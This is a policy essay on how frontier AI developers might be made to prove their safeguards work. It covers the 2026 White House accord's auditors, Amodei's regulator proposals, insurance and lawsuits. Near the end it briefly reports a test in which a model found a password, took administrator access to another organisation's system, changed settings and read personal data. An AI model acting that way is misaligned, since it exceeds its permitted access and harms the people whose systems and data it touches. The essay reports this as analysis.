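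The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Fortune (2026) reported that officials went over the resulting test framework with several developers in August but would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Officials can have a good reason to keep the contents of a test secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. Keeping the pass mark secret is harder to defend, because outsiders then can't tell what a developer has shown by passing.

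In September, senators were drafting a bill that came much closer to requiring developers to demonstrate safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The commerce secretary could reportedly also ask a developer for proof that it had taken reasonable steps.

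That last power would move part of the burden of proof to the developer, but how much depends on wording that nobody has published. If a developer can prove "reasonable steps" by showing that it did what its competitors do, the duty adds little to current practice. British safety law also uses the word "reasonably", but it requires employers to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The 1962 drug law had more effect because Congress specified what counted as evidence. A similar clause for AI might require independent tests with the safeguards switched on and off.

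The senators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so if its duty of care is weak, developers might have to provide less evidence than before.

Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Opponents had blocked a separate bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to new models before their release. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a law on AI, though the White House may resist it.

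### What the accord's auditors will check

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense.

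Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of control. The first is "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The provision on hacking follows directly from the summer's incidents. An internal team then checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

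The auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what it intends, so the auditors compare the controls with the company's own design. If a developer wants its classifier to catch 80% of dangerous requests and an auditor finds that it catches 82%, the control is operating as intended. The auditor need not consider whether catching 80% is enough to make an attack unlikely.

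An audit of this kind on Piper Alpha would have found the blocked nozzles, because the operator intended them to spray water, but it might well have passed the fire pumps, because the crew had deliberately set them to manual start. Offshore verifiers also check equipment against standards the owner wrote, but the owner must first justify those standards and get its safety case accepted. No outsider has to accept an AI company's controls before they are audited.

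On 3 December the companies and the government's task force agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its controls. By 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and, if possible, hold the first meeting of its board committee. Stan pointed out on 6 December that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

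The scope of the controls is also unsettled. The White House wants them to monitor models "around critical areas", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord gives examples of these areas, but they were still not fully defined after the December meeting, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

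Auditors have complained about the lack of rules for their own work. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would also protect careful firms from cheaper competitors who do less. Both sell audits and would benefit from a larger and better regulated market. But their worry has a precedent in the steamboat law of 1838, which had owners pay for inspections and did not specify what inspectors should look for.

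The audits could still be useful. They may find controls that a company has documented but not put into practice, and a board committee that has read an unfavourable report will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know of the problems. If Congress writes a law in 2027, a group of firms will already have some experience of auditing. However, a favourable report will show at most that a company's safeguards run as designed.

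### Amodei's proposal for an aviation-style regulator

Amodei has made the most detailed proposal from inside the industry for changing this. In June 2026 he argued that the risks had become clear enough to justify going beyond transparency, and that AI resembled cars, aircraft and drugs. He proposed an agency like the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test models above a certain amount of computing power in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation authorised and inspected by the government. The government could block a release if it found the risks unacceptable.

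In September he added evaluators who would work inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees, and check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law. It invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Evaluators with such access could catch changes like the one Boeing made to MCAS, which key FAA engineers never heard about. But METR was there by invitation and had no power to stop anything.

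In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, Amodei set out five principles for a law. Besides risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, he wanted speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a way to slow the most advanced development as a whole. The government would block the training or deployment of models that exceeded certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

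The June proposal is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An aircraft maker cannot get a certificate until it shows that the design meets the rules, so missing evidence counts against the maker. In Amodei's list, the government may block a model if it determines from the tests that the risks are unacceptable. If the tests are inconclusive, the model could presumably go on sale. The November wording is closer to the aviation approach, provided the developer has to show the improvement in safety.

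A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's definition of a catastrophe uses the same figures. Such a limit keeps the government from blocking models over minor or political complaints. But someone still has to estimate how likely the harm is, and whoever has to produce that estimate will usually lose when the evidence is poor.

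### Capture and delay

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. One common suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

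Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a costly test may protect them from new rivals. The threshold for computing power reduces this problem, because most small developers would fall below it. Capture through expertise is harder to avoid. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test their models, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to fail its model. Aviation has the same difficulty. Boeing, for example, had influence over the engineers who approved its work on the FAA's behalf. Yet companies have more control under the voluntary accord than they would under a licensing system, so the risk of capture is more a reason to design an agency carefully than to keep the present arrangement.

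Trump objected to the delay that a review would cause. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day review would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and a 30-day review would use up a twelfth to a sixth. The loss would not grow with every model as long as developers could train the next one while they waited, and it would be smaller if they prepared their evidence during development. But the delays could add up if the government also restricted training, as Amodei now proposes. He accepts that slowing down safely would eventually require some coordination with China.

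People used to complain that the FDA was slow to approve drugs, but those complaints faded after companies began to pay fees for its reviews. Similar fees might speed up reviews of AI models.

### The lack of a test and of people to run it

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the 1938 law with Sin, has also considered whether the same kind of approval would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as requiring certain minimum experiments and making a licence depend on the results. They conclude that simply copying this approach would work poorly for frontier AI.

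One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, whereas developers update a model repeatedly and customers connect it to new tools or train it further. A test of the original version may reveal little about the one people use. Responsibility is also spread among the developer, the companies that build on the model and the users.

Nobody can list all the possible harms from AI or put sensible probabilities on them. The FDA can ask whether a blood-pressure drug lowers blood pressure, while an AI regulator would have to ask whether a model could contribute to a disaster that has never happened. The harm may also spread far beyond the customer who accepted the risk. When a drug causes harm, it is usually to the people who take it, but a model that helps someone start an epidemic endangers everyone.

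Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests. FDA did learn in this way, since Congress began requiring well-controlled studies some years before FDA defined them. But researchers had been running randomised drug trials since the 1940s, so FDA could adopt a method that already worked. AI developers have no equally trusted way to measure how much a safeguard reduces the risk of a catastrophe. A law passed now might make a weak test official, leaving developers less reason to look for a better one.

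An imperfect test can still be useful. A regulator could require developers to show that testers with a fixed budget failed to get past a safeguard, much as aviation regulators require a standardized evacuation test. The pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and a pass would not establish the risk in real use, but the test would at least rule out safeguards that fail easily.

Somebody would have to run these tests. If six developers each released a new model every two months and each review took 90 days, evaluators would have about nine reviews under way at any time. Desai thinks the work needs people who understand models and attacks as well as people trained to examine a company's controls, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's part. An AI agency would have to recruit quickly, as HSE did when it took over offshore safety, but it would be hiring from a small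 field and competing with the salaries of the companies it supervised. If it couldn't recruit enough people, it would probably end up accepting the developers' own tests.

### Defences outside the developer

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more of the effort into society's resilience, meaning its ability to resist and recover from harm whichever model caused it. Hospitals can keep offline copies of their records, for instance, and software companies can repair flaws faster. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects.

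Unlike approval, resilience protects against models that no American or European agency controls. A developer abroad may publish a model's weights, and anyone can then remove its safeguards. A hospital with good backups is safer whether or not the attacker's model has safeguards. Resilience is also easier to improve gradually, because ordinary cyberattacks happen often enough to show which defences fail.

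It works less well for harms that spread too fast or can't be reversed, such as an engineered epidemic. It also moves costs from a few rich developers to thousands of hospitals, water companies and local governments that did not create the risk and may not be able to pay. These defences are mitigations too, so someone has to check whether they work. A hospital can't be sure it can restore its records from a backup if it has never tried, just as a platform owner can't be sure the fire pumps work if they have never been run.

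## Insurers, courts and investors as pressure on AI developers

When an AI model causes harm, the victims may sue the developer, and its insurer or shareholders may bear the cost. Insurers, courts and investors therefore have reasons to care about safeguards even where no regulator does. They can sometimes demand evidence that safeguards work, but they often have easier ways to protect themselves.

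### When insurers act as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers often do a regulator's job. An insurer can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, require precautions and refuse cover. Boiler insurers did all of this. Car insurers are a later example. LawAI, a think tank, credits them with funding crash ratings and lobbying for compulsory airbags. Crash ratings are unusually good evidence because researchers can compare them with outcomes in real crashes.

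Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often exclude a risk or cap what they will pay instead of making their customers safer. An insurer that pays for a customer's safety improvements may lose that customer to a rival the next year. Evidence from insurance for company directors supports their view. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2007 that directors' insurers did very little to monitor how companies were run, although the insurers would have to pay for the results of bad management.

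A cap on payouts also limits how much safety an insurer wants. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $20 million or $20 billion.

### Nuclear power and the limits of private insurance

In 1957 American insurers pooled their money and could still offer only $60 million of liability cover per reactor. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Reactor makers told Congress they would not go ahead without protection against claims on that scale.

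Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act. Owners of large reactors had to buy all the private insurance available, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Victims could claim no more than the combined $560 million, which was 8% of the worst-case property damage.

The Act let companies build reactors whatever insurers thought of the largest accidents. Without it, the insurers' reluctance might have stopped the industry until somebody produced better evidence of safety. The insurers still inspected plants, but they had at most $60 million at stake in each. The main demand for evidence came from the AEC, which also wanted reactors built. In 1966 Congress made owners give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radioactivity. This would help victims get paid, but it also meant a court might never have to decide whether the owner's safety measures had been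 adequate.

In the Act's defense, insurers had almost no experience with reactors in 1957, so perhaps no evidence would have persuaded them. Without the Act, there might have been few commercial reactors to learn from.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from the industry. After a major accident, every reactor owner must now contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to more than $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial stake in the safety of the others. After Three Mile Island, the owners also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer uses the institute's findings when setting premiums. Fear that another accident would close the whole industry was probably a stronger motive for this than the shared payments. But the later system still gives companies a much better reason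 to check safety than the 1957 one did.

### Exclusions for companies that use AI

Most of the current debate about AI insurance concerns companies that use AI. A builder or a factory normally buys general liability insurance, which pays if the business injures someone or damages their property. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI losses they had not considered when setting premiums. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) compares these losses to hacking losses about twenty years ago, which insurers excluded from ordinary policies and then covered in separate ones.

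The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional AI exclusions in July 2025 that insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. If a contractor uses AI only for one cost estimate, the insurer might refuse a later claim connected to that estimate, as Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

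Nobody has a reliable count of how many insurers use these exclusions. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records in state filings by 31 July 2026, with 2,369 already in force. A year earlier there were none. But an insurer that filed two forms in 49 states might account for 98 records, so the 2,369 could represent as few as 25 such insurers. Another Rosanes article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that five large companies, including Chubb and Travelers, had filed by April. One of the five, AIG, told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to *The coverage gap*. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

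John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that AI claim activity was "very limited" and warned that broad AI exclusions would cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Doyle has an interest in keeping it available. Although claims have been few so far, insurers have good reason to worry that many customers could claim at once.

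Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The insurer would pay an average of $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will rarely pay more than $130 million in a year. If all the companies use the same model and fail together because of a single fault, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in 100. Boiler insurers rarely faced this problem, because one explosion did not make distant boilers explode.

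Excluding AI from cover is a sensible response to that risk, but it creates no demand for evidence, because a company with excellent safeguards can lose the same cover as one with none. Customers who lose cover might ask the developer to pay for any losses. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Such a promise gives the developer a reason to prevent losses, but does not require it to show the customer that its safeguards work.

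### What specialist insurers ask for

Some insurers sell policies written for AI losses. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to insurers, says these policies are usually narrow and have low limits. They mostly suit small, frequent losses. Some insurers use benchmarks, technical evaluations or certificates to decide whom to cover, and others pay when an AI system's measured performance falls short.

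Such performance policies come closest to requiring proof that a system works. For instance, an insurer might promise to pay if a system that checks machine parts misses more than 2% of defects. Before selling that policy, the insurer would need to know what share of defects the system misses now, so it would want the system tested on parts with known defects. It could then compare the test result with the system's record in the factory.

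Cyber insurance is a less demanding model. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI site, recommends it because insurers send applicants long questionnaires about their safeguards and charge less when the safeguards are good. But the answers are only the applicants' own claims. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it required a second login step across its systems, and Travelers did not discover until after the attack that it used the step only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

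Cyber questionnaires may also cover the wrong safeguards. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. She made these judgments herself and sells an alternative, and publicly reported incidents may not be typical. But a second login step, for example, clearly cannot check whether a chatbot's answer is correct.

AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI systems, is developing more relevant tests. It plans one for how likely a system is to produce content that encourages self-harm, according to *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer*. Fifty backers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, are to help develop its certification standard. They know their systems well, but they also benefit from a standard they can pass. An AIUC employee co-wrote Transformer's *Insurance might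 be the key to making AI secure*, which argues that insurers profit by measuring risk accurately. An insurer does have an incentive to measure accurately if it relies on a certificate and must pay when the certificate is wrong.

### Cover for the developers

Developers need much more insurance than most of their customers. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although another source told the paper the figure was much lower. Anthropic agreed that year to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books, and its insurance did not cover the full amount.

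Anthropic warned in its share prospectus (S-1), filed on 26 October 2026, that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports a further warning that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. Nuclear reactor owners faced the same shortage of insurance in 1957.

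Without insurance, a developer still has its own money at risk, but it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and halves a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, so society should want it. But if the developer is worth $300 billion, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of only $1.5 billion for its shareholders, so they would do better not to buy it.

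People disagree about whether insurers could price such risks at all. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes one camp that doubts it, pointing out that cyber insurance is still immature after two decades. Another camp suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors well in normal years but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. Buyers would want to know how likely the disaster was, so somebody would have to examine the safeguards. But like insurers, buyers would lack data on past losses, and they might demand a very high return instead.

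In September 2026 Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, made four proposals for expanding the AI insurance market so that insurance would speed up the adoption of AI instead of slowing it. A government backstop like the one in the Price-Anderson Act could make the largest AI risks easier to insure. But the AEC could refuse to license a reactor, and no American agency has that power over an AI model. Copying only the financial half of the system would therefore relieve developers of some of the cost of a disaster without requiring any proof of safety. Congress could instead offer the backstop only to developers whose safety case an independent reviewer had accepted. It could also copy the 1975 rule and make developers pay towards each other's disasters, which would give them a reason to inspect one another.

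### What a court can make a developer prove

A person harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence, but must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L.

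Precautions rarely remove the whole risk, so the calculation also depends on how well they work. Suppose a chatbot company expects its product to cause $5 million of serious harm a year, and could pay $2 million a year for staff to follow up worrying conversations. If the staff would prevent 60% of the harm, they would save $3 million, and the company is careless not to hire them. If they would prevent only 30%, they would save $1.5 million, which is less than they cost, and the company is not careless to go without them. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides have a reason to argue about how well the precaution would have worked.

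In a negligence case the injured person normally bears the burden of proof, but product liability law can shift it to the maker. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that injured its driver, California's Supreme Court held that once the victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is close to requiring makers to demonstrate safety, but it applies only after someone has been hurt. To use the rule against an AI developer, a victim would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product.

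Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Character.AI's safeguards had been adequate.

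Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nothing had stopped the conversations. If so, OpenAI had a working detector that did little to lower the risk. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that tests using short conversations would miss. In November 2025 the company denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had evaded its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. That figure shows that one safeguard operated, but not that it was effective. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that month, some also over suicides.

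If such a case gets far enough, the victim's lawyers can demand internal test results and emails and question employees under oath, a process called discovery. They may find doubts that the company never published, as happened in the hearing on reactor cooling. But a developer with damaging test results has a strong reason to settle early, which ends discovery. Judges also often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential.

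Courts are also better suited to some harms than others. A family suing over a chatbot's conversations with their child may have a complete record of them. If a terrorist used a model to help make a weapon, the victims would have to show what the model contributed and why its developer should answer for someone else's crime. Anthropic's settlement with authors was large partly because copyright law sets damages for each work, so the authors did not each have to prove what the copying had cost them. The financial pressure was greatest where damages were easy to calculate, in a case that had nothing to do with whether Anthropic's models were safe.

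### What developers tell customers and investors

Companies can also face legal action for overstated claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. This puts the burden of proof on the company, but only for claims it chooses to make. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, a listed company, of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons in schools. One scanner had missed a knife that a student later used in a stabbing. Evolv settled and let some schools cancel their contracts. Sellers reports that Anthropic has received an investigative demand from the FTC, which can use such demands to obtain internal documents.

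Securities law similarly lets investors who buy shares in a public offering recover losses if the company's registration statement was misleading about something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an opinion can mislead, and that a company may be liable if it leaves out important facts about the basis for its opinion. A developer that wrote "we believe our classifiers are effective" in its registration statement would risk liability if it didn't disclose that its own testers had got past them within hours.

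The banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they made a reasonable investigation, so they have a reason to ask for test results privately, and they can refuse to take part. But they only need to satisfy themselves that the prospectus is accurate, and a warning is much easier to support than a claim of safety.

Anthropic's prospectus contains about 94 pages of warnings. The company says that its safeguards may fail or that people may get around them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also says that its models' abilities may grow faster than it can "develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026), and that it may become less able to measure how well its models share its aims. These candid warnings also protect Anthropic, because an investor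 who has read them will find it hard to claim later that the company promised reliable safeguards. In a safety case, by contrast, Anthropic would have to argue that its safeguards were good enough.

Warnings can also mislead investors. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that investors could sue Google's parent company for describing a security failure as a possibility when one had allegedly already happened. The ruling gives companies a reason to report real incidents. Mills cites Anthropic's account of a test in which one of its models found a password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their tasks.

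Critics think the prospectus still plays down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. Before the filing, The State of AI, a small news site, had pointed out that a senior Anthropic researcher's public warnings could count against the company if it understated the risk. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus is for shareholders and calls for a second one about risks to everyone else.

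Shareholder lawsuits are seriously limited as a source of pressure for safety, since shareholders can profit from a product that harms other people. They can usually sue only if they lose money, typically because bad news has lowered the share price. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found that MCAS posed a safety problem. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, about one day's revenue, to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charges that it had misled investors. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle a separate shareholder suit claiming that the board had neglected safety. Those cases revealed evidence of how Boeing had judged its own aircraft, but only after 346 people had died.
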